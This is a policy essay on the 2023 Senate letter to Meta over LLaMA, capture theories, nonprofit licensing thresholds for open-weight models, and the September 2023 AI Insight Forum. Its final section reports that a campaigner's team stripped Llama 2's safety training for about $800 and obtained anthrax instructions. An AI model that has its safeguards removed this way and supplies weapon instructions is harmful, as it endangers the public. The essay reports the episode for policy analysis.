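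Of these, only Thierer's account fits the alliance version, and it doesn't require coordination. Falcon and Weber suggested something closer to the pretext version, but neither offered evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft was involved in the letter. Weber's explanation also became less plausible six weeks later, when Meta released Llama 2 with Microsoft as its partner. A company desperate to stop Meta's open models would not have helped distribute one. Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI, but it also rented out computers on which customers could run OpenAI's or Meta's models.

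The objections to the letter's substance were stronger. Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but he did not think its release was an unacceptable risk, because the largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were bigger and more capable. LLaMA was better than what open-source groups had produced, but not dramatically larger. He thought it was often better to regulate the use of a technology than access to it.

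Manning and Falcon both pointed out that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a 40-billion-parameter model, which they considered even better than LLaMA. Manning concluded that LLaMA had made little difference to how fast such models spread. Falcon wondered what Congress could do about the Emirati model. Their point is a good reason not to expect much from a rule that binds only American companies. It does not show that the senators singled out Meta unfairly, since they had far more influence over a company in California than over an institute in Abu Dhabi.

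Vipul Ved Prakash, a co-founder of the AI company Together, called the letter a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology". Prakash had helped build a widely used spam filter, and he said spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. His argument is persuasive about bulk spam, but less so about the senators' own example, a personal message in which someone pretends to be the recipient's son and asks for money.

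Prakash also feared that Congress would hand control of AI to a few companies that had "proactively shaped the debate". He had a commercial interest too, as his company ran RedPajama, a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data and build open models from it. By Andreessen's standard, that interest would make him as suspect as the people he criticised, but it does not change the merit of his argument about spam.

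### Llama 2 as a reply

On 18 July, about a month after the senators' deadline, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. By releasing the model, Meta in effect answered several of the senators' questions, whether or not it ever wrote back to them.

Meta said more about safety when it released Llama 2. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, reported that outside parties had red-teamed the model, meaning they had tried to make it do things Meta wanted to prevent. The senators had asked about this kind of work in their third question. Meta also published an acceptable use policy, which prohibited using Llama 2 for crime or warfare, and a Responsible Use Guide for developers. Meta argued that releasing the model would improve safety because thousands of developers would find problems that Meta could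 fix.

The senators had hinted that Meta should control access to its weights more tightly, but Meta widened it. Their first question was about how carefully Meta had vetted researchers, and their fifth was about whether it could have kept the weights on its own computers. They may have hoped that embarrassment over the leak would make Meta more cautious about sharing weights, but with Llama 2 it offered them to almost anyone who accepted its licence. Vetting no longer mattered, because there was no longer a secret to leak.

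The use policy did not answer the sixth question either. The senators had asked which models Meta itself would hold back, but the policy prohibited certain uses of Llama 2. It also did little to answer the second question, about tracking misuse, because Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines.

New America, a think tank sympathetic to open models, reviewed the guide in *Responsible Use* (2023) and found that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in the developers who built on Llama 2. The guide asked them to imagine how people might abuse their products, test for it and set up ways for users to report problems. New America thought this was a lot to ask but not too much. It complained that the advice was too vague to help even well-meaning developers, and it wanted worked examples. Developers with bad intentions would ignore the guide altogether.

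It is hard to know whether the letter contributed to the better documentation. Meta had other reasons to provide it, since the company was now offering businesses a model to build products on. Blumenthal noticed the improvement but did not claim credit for it.

### The hearing of 25 July

One week after the release of Llama 2, the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two academics, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Hendrix's *Transcript* of the July hearing (2023) shows that Blumenthal did not bring up open models until near the end. He said that Meta had released the first LLaMA with little thought for the risks and the second with more documentation of its safety work, but he suspected that "business decisions may have been driving its agenda".

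Amodei was the mildest witness on open weights, although one would expect him to have been the harshest if closed labs were behind the concern. He said that open source was good for most of science, that smaller open models were not seriously dangerous, and that even for the open models released so far "the risks are relatively limited". He worried about what would happen if companies kept releasing larger ones. Anthropic's tests suggested that within two or three years AI might supply the missing knowledge for a large biological attack. He reminded the senators that once a model's weights are released, it is "entirely out of your hands", and he wanted Congress to challenge supporters of open release to solve that problem.

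Bengio, who had no AI lab's product to protect, went further. Asked about threats to elections, he said that one immediate fix would be "to avoid releasing more of these pre-trained large models", and that governments could make this happen because very few companies could train them. He had supported open source throughout his career, but he repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether people would want to open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. He wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and keep updating the definition. Russell compared open release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and argued that a warning on the packet about how much to keep in one place would not free the seller from liability.

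The witnesses' analogies went further than their evidence. Enriched uranium has few everyday uses, whereas people were already using open models for ordinary work, and nobody at the hearing described a serious harm that Llama 2 had caused. The capture charge depends on who was making the argument. The proposal that would have hurt Meta most came from an academic, while Anthropic's chief executive asked mainly for safety tests that his own company would also have to pass.

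Some of the proposals would still have been harder on open models than on closed ones. Russell wanted the government to order companies to recall any system that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. OpenAI could obey such an order by switching off a model, but Meta could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Amodei agreed that regulators needed a way to recall or modify models that turned out to be unsafe. A recall rule would therefore give closed labs an advantage even if its supporters wanted it only for safety, as the alliance version predicts.

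The subcommittee's choice of witnesses may also have mattered. Across the two hearings, it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, an IBM executive and three academics. None of the six came to defend the release of powerful weights. Blumenthal called open source "a complicated issue", but the three witnesses he asked about it in July all had serious worries.

### How the senators treated the closed labs

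Blumenthal and Hawley also criticized the closed labs, Hawley much more harshly than Blumenthal. In July, Hawley first asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which Amodei agreed was at least 10%, bought for about $300 million. Hawley compared this with Microsoft's reported stake of nearly 49% in OpenAI, and asked whether Google would build Anthropic's model into its search engine. Amodei could not rule it out. Hawley said that control of AI by a handful of companies was "a huge, huge problem".

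Later in the same hearing, Hawley attacked OpenAI over a Wall Street Journal report about workers in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT. The workers earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average, which he called immoral exploitation. OpenAI said it had believed the pay was over $12 an hour, and Hawley suggested that the company was hiding behind its contractor.

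The two senators' offices publicised different parts of the hearing. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, quoted the witnesses at length on the dangers of open models. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, emphasised Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies. The letter to Meta does not show how much of Hawley's interest was in the companies it supposedly helped.

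Their first joint bill on AI, introduced between the May and July hearings, was also aimed at the whole industry. It would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so that people could sue over harms from AI. Blumenthal told the July hearing that "agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate" and that private lawsuits were a good check on this. Such suits would be a serious risk for a closed lab with millions of paying customers.

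The senators did reject the demand that would have hurt the closed labs most. In March, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Hawley asked Altman about it at a hearing in May, and Altman said he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal agreed with him and warned that other countries would carry on while America was "sticking our head in the sand". Opposing a pause suited OpenAI, but it was also the common view in Congress. Senator Cory Booker said at the same hearing that nobody was going to pause.

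In early September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Companies that developed sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have to register with an independent oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). That body would grant licences and could audit applicants, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The framework kept the right to sue and the exclusion from Section 230, and added export controls and rules to protect consumers and children.

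The senators' framework is the best evidence in their record for the alliance version of the capture charge. Altman had asked them for a licensing agency in May, and they proposed one in September. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that campaigned for AI safety laws, supported licences for models like GPT-4. It also quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, who called the framework "a strong and positive step". Campaigners, senators and Microsoft all liked the same document, much as environmental groups and eastern coal interests had liked the scrubber rule.

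The comparison is limited because the coal interests gained from the details of the scrubber rule, while several details of the framework would have hurt Microsoft and OpenAI. They would have needed licences from the start, because GPT-4 was the standard example of a model that required one. They would also have faced lawsuits, under a provision Altman had not asked for. Microsoft may have supported the framework because it expected to cope with the rules better than its competitors would, or because it preferred to be polite about a two-page outline that was a long way from becoming law.

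Hawley remained critical of the industry despite its support. That same month the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, invited Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and other technology leaders to a private forum on AI. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reports that Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". He thought it absurd to treat advice from such companies as a breakthrough, and objected that they were giving it in private. He saw Meta and OpenAI as part of the same problem. His hostility to large companies predated the dispute, as he had already written a book called *The Tyranny of Big Tech*.

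The subcommittee stayed interested in the closed labs after the argument about LLaMA had faded. Hendrix's *Transcript* of a September 2024 hearing titled "Insiders' Perspectives" lists former employees of OpenAI and Google among the witnesses. On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, every developer whose systems exceed a set amount of training compute would have to take part and submit its models before putting them on the market. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty for refusing at $1 million a day or more.

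Unlike a recall rule, this bill treats open and closed developers alike. Both would have to submit their models before release, which is the last point at which a government can act on open weights. The closed labs also seem to have little to gain from the bill, since they train the largest models and would be among the first to face the tests and fines. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the proposal with White House warnings that regulation could slow American companies in their competition with China. In June 2026, LegisLetter listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

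## The licensing rules that nonprofits proposed in 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley's outline of September 2023 would have required licences for sophisticated AI models, but it set no numerical threshold. Several nonprofits suggested thresholds that year, and much of the argument about open weights depended on them. A threshold above every existing open model would have changed nothing for Meta at first, while a lower one could have stopped companies from publishing models no better than those already in use.

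### What each group asked for

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency asked 34 questions and sought advice on audits, assessments and certifications. It received more than 1,400 responses. NTIA had no power to license anyone, so even the strictest responses could serve only as advice.

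The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit best known for a one-sentence public statement on the dangers of AI, sent its comment in June. The blogger 1a3orn quoted the key passage in an article of January 2024, which Ben's Bites (2024), an AI news site, reposted. The group wanted special rules for "powerful AI systems", and a system would count as powerful if it met any one of these tests:

- training compute of, for example, 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations), which the comment described as roughly what GPT-3 took;
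- a large number of parameters, for example 80 billion;
- a high benchmark score, for example more than 70% on MMLU.

The compute figure would change over time to account for better algorithms. 1a3orn took this to mean the figure would fall, which must be right, since better algorithms need less compute to reach the same ability.

The Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation that lobbied in Washington, launched on 28 August, about six weeks after the release of Llama 2. Its head, Thomas Larsen, wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (2023) that it wanted to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. A new federal authority would track AI hardware and license advanced systems, and could shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would also be strictly liable for extreme harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

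The group's first definition of frontier AI also covered any model that met one of several tests. Judging by the online discussion of the group's launch, which the Center for AI Policy (2023) joined, a model would have needed a licence if it scored 70% on MMLU, was trained on a trillion tokens, or exceeded a parameter limit that commenters gave as 80 billion in one place and 70 billion in another.

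The Future Society, a think tank, wrote *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) for the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act. The paper divided the field into ordinary generative AI systems, with more than 400 providers, and two classes of general-purpose model. About 14 providers made Type I models and about ten made the cutting-edge Type II models, with six companies in both groups. Type II models would face the full list of requirements. The think tank proposed to sort models by how general their abilities were, using training compute as a stand-in until someone found a better measure. Its summary of the plan gives no figures for the thresholds, but 1a3orn reported that Type II began at 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU.

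PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI, proposed the lowest threshold. It wanted developers to seek approval for training runs "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)", as 1a3orn quoted it. OpenAI's GPT-2, published in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could barely keep to a subject for a page. Such a rule would come close to requiring permission for language models in general.

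### Which models the thresholds would have caught

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate its training compute. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

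Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. For the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, the calculation gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the Center for AI Safety's threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version took ten times as much compute, well over the threshold. The table applies the same rule to other models of the period and includes a later threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the Center for AI Policy adopted after critics attacked its first one.

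| Model | Weights | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Closed | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| PaLM | Closed | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| LLaMA 13B | Leaked | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | None |
| LLaMA 65B | Leaked | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Falcon 40B | Open | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
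| Llama 2 7B | Open | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | None |
| Llama 2 13B | Open | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | Open | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | Open | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Both |

Some Llama 2 models were above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and others were below it. A well-funded start-up could afford to reach it. Training LLaMA 65B took about a million chip-hours, and 10^23 FLOP is a little under a fifth of that compute. The Alpaca team would have paid at most about $4 an hour to rent the same kind of chip, and at that price, reaching the threshold would cost less than $800,000. A leading model cost at least ten times as much, so the threshold was far below the frontier.

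The other tests also had problems. A limit of 80 billion parameters would have covered GPT-3 but not LLaMA 13B, which beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% on MMLU, a point below the 70% threshold, but dozens of fine-tuned versions already scored above 70% when the Center for AI Policy launched. If that had been the only test, Meta could have published the model without a licence, but a hobbyist who raised its score by two points would have needed one.

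Counting tokens was the worst idea, because it ignores the size of the model. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of the Center for AI Safety's figure, but the token rule would have covered that model. It would also have covered every version of Llama 2, including the smallest.

The later threshold of 3 × 10^24 did much better, as it covered none of Meta's models up to that point. The only open model in the table that it covered was Falcon 180B, which came from the institute in Abu Dhabi and so was beyond the reach of American law. Oddly, it would have missed PaLM, one of the closed models that campaigners cited as examples of what they wanted to license.

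### Duties that only closed developers could meet

None of these thresholds depended on whether a developer published its weights. GPT-3 and LLaMA 65B both exceeded the Center for AI Safety's threshold, and GPT-4 exceeded it by more. The problem for open models was what the proposals required of developers above the thresholds.

The Future Society, in the passages 1a3orn quoted, wanted providers of Type II models to be able to "retract already deployed models", and to monitor each model's behaviour continuously and report anything odd. As with the recall orders that Stuart Russell suggested to the senators, OpenAI could comply for GPT-4, but Meta could not for a copy of Llama 2 on someone's laptop. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* suggested that companies might have to strengthen their security before training a frontier model, so that adversaries could not steal it.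 A company that planned to offer the model as a free download could hardly meet that requirement.

David Evan Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, described the same asymmetry as a supporter of regulation. Harris had worked at Meta and taught at the University of California, Berkeley. He set out to design rules for open models and concluded that nearly all of them made sense for closed models too. The only difference, he wrote, was that closed developers would find it much easier to comply. He proposed severe rules, including a pause on new open releases until developers could show that bad actors could not easily strip out the safety features, and registration of every system that passed any one of several thresholds. One threshold was 10^26 FLOP, but it was redundant because another was a training cost of $100,000, which even the smallest Llama 2 would have exceeded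 several times over.

Some researchers hoped that technology would solve the problem. In its March 2024 comment to NTIA, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI under control, discussed models that would run only on particular hardware and models trained to be difficult to fine-tune for certain harmful tasks (MIRI 2024). It wrote that without something like this, there was probably no way to regain control over published weights. It admitted that the systems of the day were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it counted outside research as a good reason to keep current models more open, but it asked for a precedent that would bind later models.

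A duty to be able to recall a dangerous model isn't necessarily capture, even if only closed labs can meet it. The scrubber law that Yandle described was suspicious because it imposed costs where it did little good. Open developers can't meet a recall duty because they can't do anything about a dangerous model once it is out, which is the risk the duty is meant to address. This defence depends on the model being dangerous, so the duty is easy to justify at a high compute threshold but hard to justify at 10^23 FLOP. If regulators applied it to Llama 2 13B, they would put a heavy burden on open developers to deal with a risk that hardly anyone thought the model posed, and would shield closed labs from competition with little benefit to safety.

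Not every duty has this effect. An open developer can register a training run, test the finished model, let outsiders test it, publish the results and buy insurance. Each of these steps either happens before the developer releases the weights or doesn't depend on where the weights are.

### Checking 1a3orn's list

In the article, the blogger 1a3orn argued that many safety groups had "advocated bans that would have criminalized the open-sourcing" of models that existed by January 2024, and that more had tried to hold open models at about their current level. 1a3orn wrote it to rebut a common reassurance that these groups wanted to restrict only a handful of future models and had never tried to ban the open models already in use.

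The entry on the Center for AI Safety is mostly right. All but the smallest of the three Llama 2 models were over 10^23 FLOP, and fine-tuned versions passed 70% on MMLU. The article's claim that the attached requirements "would effectively ban" open release goes beyond the quoted text, but it is a fair inference if the requirements included protecting weights from theft. The group also gave its thresholds as examples, so a regulator following its advice could have chosen higher ones.

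The Center for AI Policy's own replies confirm the charge in its case. Its first token rule covered models that thousands of people were using. The article also reported the group's revised thresholds, but it left out the group's promise to exempt existing open models, made during a launch discussion in which 1a3orn had taken part. The article was right that the revised MMLU limit of 85% would have kept open models below GPT-4. It gave GPT-4's score as about 90%, while OpenAI had published 86.4%, but both scores exceed the limit.

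The entry on Jeffrey Ladish concerns a person more than an organisation. Ladish had warned about phishing after the LLaMA leak, and he was heading the nonprofit Palisade Research when he wrote, before Llama 2 came out, "We need government action on this asap." He thought Llama 2 was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. His appeal is the clearest attempt among these entries to stop a particular Meta release, but it was a public statement and not a draft rule.

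The Future Society belongs on the list if 1a3orn correctly reported where the think tank's Type II class began, because Llama 2 70B exceeded both limits and Meta could not have retracted it. The think tank's count of about ten Type II providers is consistent with a fairly low threshold. The Future Society also planned separate measures for governing open source, which 1a3orn's article does not discuss.

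The remaining groups' positions varied. The head of SaferAI, another nonprofit, was content with open models "up to somewhere around Llama-1". PauseAI's rule would have required approval for every model Meta had released, though it would not necessarily have blocked them. A group called StopAI wanted to eliminate all AI trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, open or closed. That would have shut down GPT-4, so the proposal cannot have been meant as a favour to OpenAI.

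1a3orn was right that several groups had proposed rules that would have prevented Meta from releasing its larger Llama 2 models if they had been in force in July 2023. "Criminalized" was too strong for most of these proposals, which involved licences and regulatory duties. The article also does not distinguish between a rule that would have stopped a past release and one that would make people delete a model they already have. The Center for AI Policy explicitly rejected requiring deletion.

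The Center for AI Safety looks worst, because what it told its readers did not fit the example threshold in its own comment to NTIA. In its newsletter, it supported licensing and wrote that start-ups and open-source developers "would likely be unaffected", since current proposals covered only a few frontier systems such as GPT-4 and PaLM. But PaLM took about 25 times as much compute as the group's example threshold. The same issue linked to news that a team in Abu Dhabi had built the world's best open-source language model, presumably Falcon 40B, which by the rule of thumb took more than twice as much compute as the threshold.

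The statement is defensible if it counts open-source developers individually, since most of them adapt other people's models and never train a large one from scratch. But they can adapt Llama 2 only if Meta is allowed to publish it, so a rule that binds Meta affects them too. The group either hadn't compared its threshold with the models then available or was thinking of a narrower scheme than the one it had sent to NTIA.

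This was a serious mistake for an organisation advising the government, and open-source developers had reason to distrust such assurances afterwards. But it is poor evidence for the pretext version of the capture charge. A front for OpenAI would be unlikely to put GPT-4 first among the systems that needed a licence. The same newsletter reported that OpenAI had successfully lobbied the European Union to keep GPT-4 from counting as a high-risk system, so the lab was working against the campaigners on the rules for its own model.

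### What the Center for AI Policy changed

The Center for AI Policy first said that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Commenters challenged this within days. One listed Llama, Falcon, RedPajama and other recent models trained on at least a trillion tokens. Another found 3,276 models on Hugging Face under the name Llama 2 and asked whether each would need government review.

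In its replies, the Center for AI Policy conceded that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe. It said the definition determined which models a regulator would have authority over, and that the regulator would approve most of them. It had deliberately set the MMLU threshold just above Llama 2. It reasoned that restricting anything weaker would be pointless because people could use Llama 2 instead, but that a stronger model might plausibly be "bootstrapped into something dangerous". It also wanted to be able to keep the best open model from improving, because it thought people would build on that model if governments ever tried to stop AI development worldwide.

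So the group did intend to keep open models at about their existing level, as 1a3orn later wrote. It said so openly and gave a reason unrelated to any lab's profits.

One critic answered that a regulator with thousands of models to approve would either obstruct harmless work until everybody hated the agency, or approve models without real scrutiny. Another gave a short form of the alliance version of the capture charge, suspecting that OpenAI and its peers would treat fines as a business expense while small developers stopped work and waited for permission.

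One commenter also thought the group was fooling itself about how few people its proposal would affect, but argued that low thresholds were unavoidable if the danger was taken seriously, and that advocates should say so. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms, and that algorithms double in efficiency every year. After ten years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to produce an equally dangerous model, because ten doublings make a factor of about a thousand. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models, while one lowered to catch them would soon cover most people who work with language models. This is a more honest case for licensing than promising that hardly anyone will be affected, though it depends on how much compute makes a model dangerous, which nobody knew.

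In response to the criticism, the group dropped the token rule, promised to exempt existing open models, and changed its description to say that the rules would cover a few labs "and people working with their models". It also planned a tiered scheme, in which developers of less powerful models would only have to report to the government. According to 1a3orn, the group said in an interview later that year that a model would be high-risk if it reached 3 × 10^24 FLOP or 85% on MMLU, and that its developer could not publish the weights.

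The Center for AI Policy continued to ask for rules that the closed labs would have disliked. Its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), sent to a committee that advises the US president, proposed that companies should need a licence before developing or deploying any new frontier model, and that the government should be able to pause dangerous projects in an emergency. It mentioned Anthropic's voluntary safety policy and argued that voluntary standards were not enough, because companies had a financial incentive to carry on even when the risks were severe.

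The Center for AI Policy published a full draft law, *Model Legislation* (2024), in April 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to the group's aims, went through it clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). Models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would face no restrictions. Developers of models above that threshold would have to register their plans and test the model every month, and if it scored 80% on certain benchmarks, they would have to stop and apply for permits. The draft set out separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment, and it exempted existing systems. Llama 2 70B would have been just under the 10^24 threshold, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta released nine days after the draft was published, took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

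The draft bill that the group published in April contained criminal penalties, so 1a3orn's word, which had been premature in January, now fitted. Someone who trained a high-concern model after the regulator had refused a permit could go to prison for ten years or more.

Some provisions were meant to prevent capture. Nobody could hold a senior post at the new agency within three years of working at a frontier lab, or while owning shares in AI companies, and senior officials could not lobby for three years after leaving. But the bill also left room for capture, because regulators would score each applicant partly on its resources and reputation, and Mowshowitz saw that they could use this to keep newcomers out. Yandle's warning signs include exemptions for existing producers. This bill exempted only their existing systems, so OpenAI would have needed permits for its next model like any other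 developer.

The draft told officials to weigh the benefits of open weights fairly and to make no automatic decisions about them. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the nonprofit that drafted it, cited this in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* against a critic who had called the bill authoritarian, and added that open-source projects would pay no application fees. Mowshowitz thought the promise of fairness was empty. Applicants for a deployment permit would be judged on how well they could trace the model's use, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent risky modifications and shut it down. An open developer would score zero on all of these, and also on the safety of the model's own behaviour, since anyone could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period", and he approved of that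 result. Mowshowitz thus supported the bill but agreed with its opponents that it would ban such models, and the text supports his reading better than Green-Lowe's.

A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) issued a new version that exempted any developer who spent less than $1 billion on training. A commenter in the 2023 discussion had proposed a similar rule for organisations that spent more than $100 million on computing for AI, which would have covered the big labs and almost nobody else. In under two years the group had narrowed its proposal from a rule that covered the smallest Llama 2 model to one aimed at the richest companies in the industry, the opposite of what a group working for those companies would have done.

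### Nonprofits on the other side

Other nonprofits opposed these rules or wanted much narrower ones. In July 2023 EleutherAI, the research lab whose director had commented on the LLaMA leak, joined Creative Commons, Hugging Face and GitHub in asking the European Union to fit its requirements to how open-source projects work. In October Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement arguing that public access and scrutiny make AI safer. The following year EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla wrote jointly to the legislator who wrote SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published, they supported the goal of responsible development but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community.

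These organisations had interests too. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Microsoft owns GitHub, so GitHub's involvement is hard to reconcile with any theory that Microsoft was trying to suppress open source.

Think tanks that answered NTIA's request also disagreed. The Center for Data Innovation opposed the whole approach. In its *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* (2023), analyst Hodan Omaar argued that many proposals rested on "the false premise that AI is fundamentally dangerous". The Foundation for American Innovation took the danger seriously in its *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, but wanted to reserve licensing for the most powerful systems, "especially ones that are yet to be developed". This is roughly the position that the Center for AI Safety had described to its readers, and it would not have required a license for Llama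 2.

People worried about AI also disagreed with each other. 1a3orn thought open models had become vital to safety research, and compared the groups on the list to environmentalists who had helped to block nuclear power, a clean source of energy. In the discussion of the Center for AI Policy's launch, one person who considered catastrophe quite likely complained that most political work by the safety community so far had done harm, partly by giving power and legitimacy to the AI companies. Andreessen, who was optimistic about AI, was making a similar argument.

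Legislators mostly chose higher thresholds or lighter duties. The EU's AI Act set the threshold for its most demanding rules at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Center for AI Safety's example and above every open model in the table. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that such thresholds assume models improve mainly through larger initial training runs, and that recent progress had undermined this assumption. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in the American states the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared several jurisdictions and found that they still had no common standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights.

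The US government came closest to licensing in June 2026, though it had no licensing law. President Trump's officials in effect limited Anthropic's deployment of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Both companies were closed labs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

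## The dispute over Llama 2 at the Senate's AI forum, September 2023

On 13 September 2023, eight weeks after Meta released Llama 2, about two-thirds of the US Senate met behind closed doors to hear from technology executives and some of their critics. One of the critics, Tristan Harris, told the room that his engineers had got instructions for a biological weapon out of Llama 2. Mark Zuckerberg, who was there, answered that people could already find such instructions online. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, and was best known for campaigning to regulate social media. (He is not the David Evan Harris who proposed rules for open models.)

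### The guests and the format

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called the meeting with three other senators, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. It was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums", which Schumer wanted because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he said Congress needed help from the people who build AI and from sceptics inside and outside the industry. He called his guests "a very balanced group".

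Most of the guests came from industry. CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data, compiled a list of 22 guests from news accounts. Twelve were current or former leaders of technology companies, including Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Two more ran trade associations for film and aerospace. The other eight were three union leaders, a university researcher and four people from nonprofits, including Harris. The Center for Humane Technology says Harris's colleague Aza Raskin was also an invited speaker.

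The guests were more evenly divided on open weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were represented, but so were Hugging Face and Meta, with Zuckerberg there for Meta. Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard from no comparable supporter of open weights at its hearings in May and July.

Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, reported for the Associated Press that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. Senators could not ask questions in the morning session, and Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters that Massachusetts had not sent her there to keep quiet. Josh Hawley, who called the guests monopolists, had said he would stay away. Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, and every guest raised a hand. The senators learned very little from this, since Altman and Zuckerberg could both agree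 while wanting different rules.

### What people said had happened

Nobody published a transcript of the first forum. Miller (2023) pointed out in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that little is known about it beyond official statements, remarks to the press and leaks. Most of what we know about the argument between Harris and Zuckerberg comes from the leaks. For the second forum, in October, Senator Schumer's office collected what participants had said, including Marc Andreessen and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

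The Washington Post published the first account, which the Press Herald also carried. Harris told the room that his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon when prompted. The report did not identify the weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private.

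The following week, two senators who had attended and another person familiar with the forum, all unnamed, told reporters that the weapon was anthrax and that Harris had described a detailed guide to making it. Both senators remembered Zuckerberg saying that people could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris reportedly replied that YouTube had no such guides, and that even if it did, they would be less detailed than Llama 2's answer.

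These accounts agree on the main points but differ on what Harris's engineers did. In the first, they removed the model's safety training. In the second, they took Llama 2 for a "test drive" and got the answer after some prompting. If the version Meta released gave that answer, Meta's safety testing had failed. If the engineers had to alter the model first, the testing may have been good, and the fault lay in publishing the weights at all. The $800 suggests that they altered it, because chatting with the model would have cost far less.

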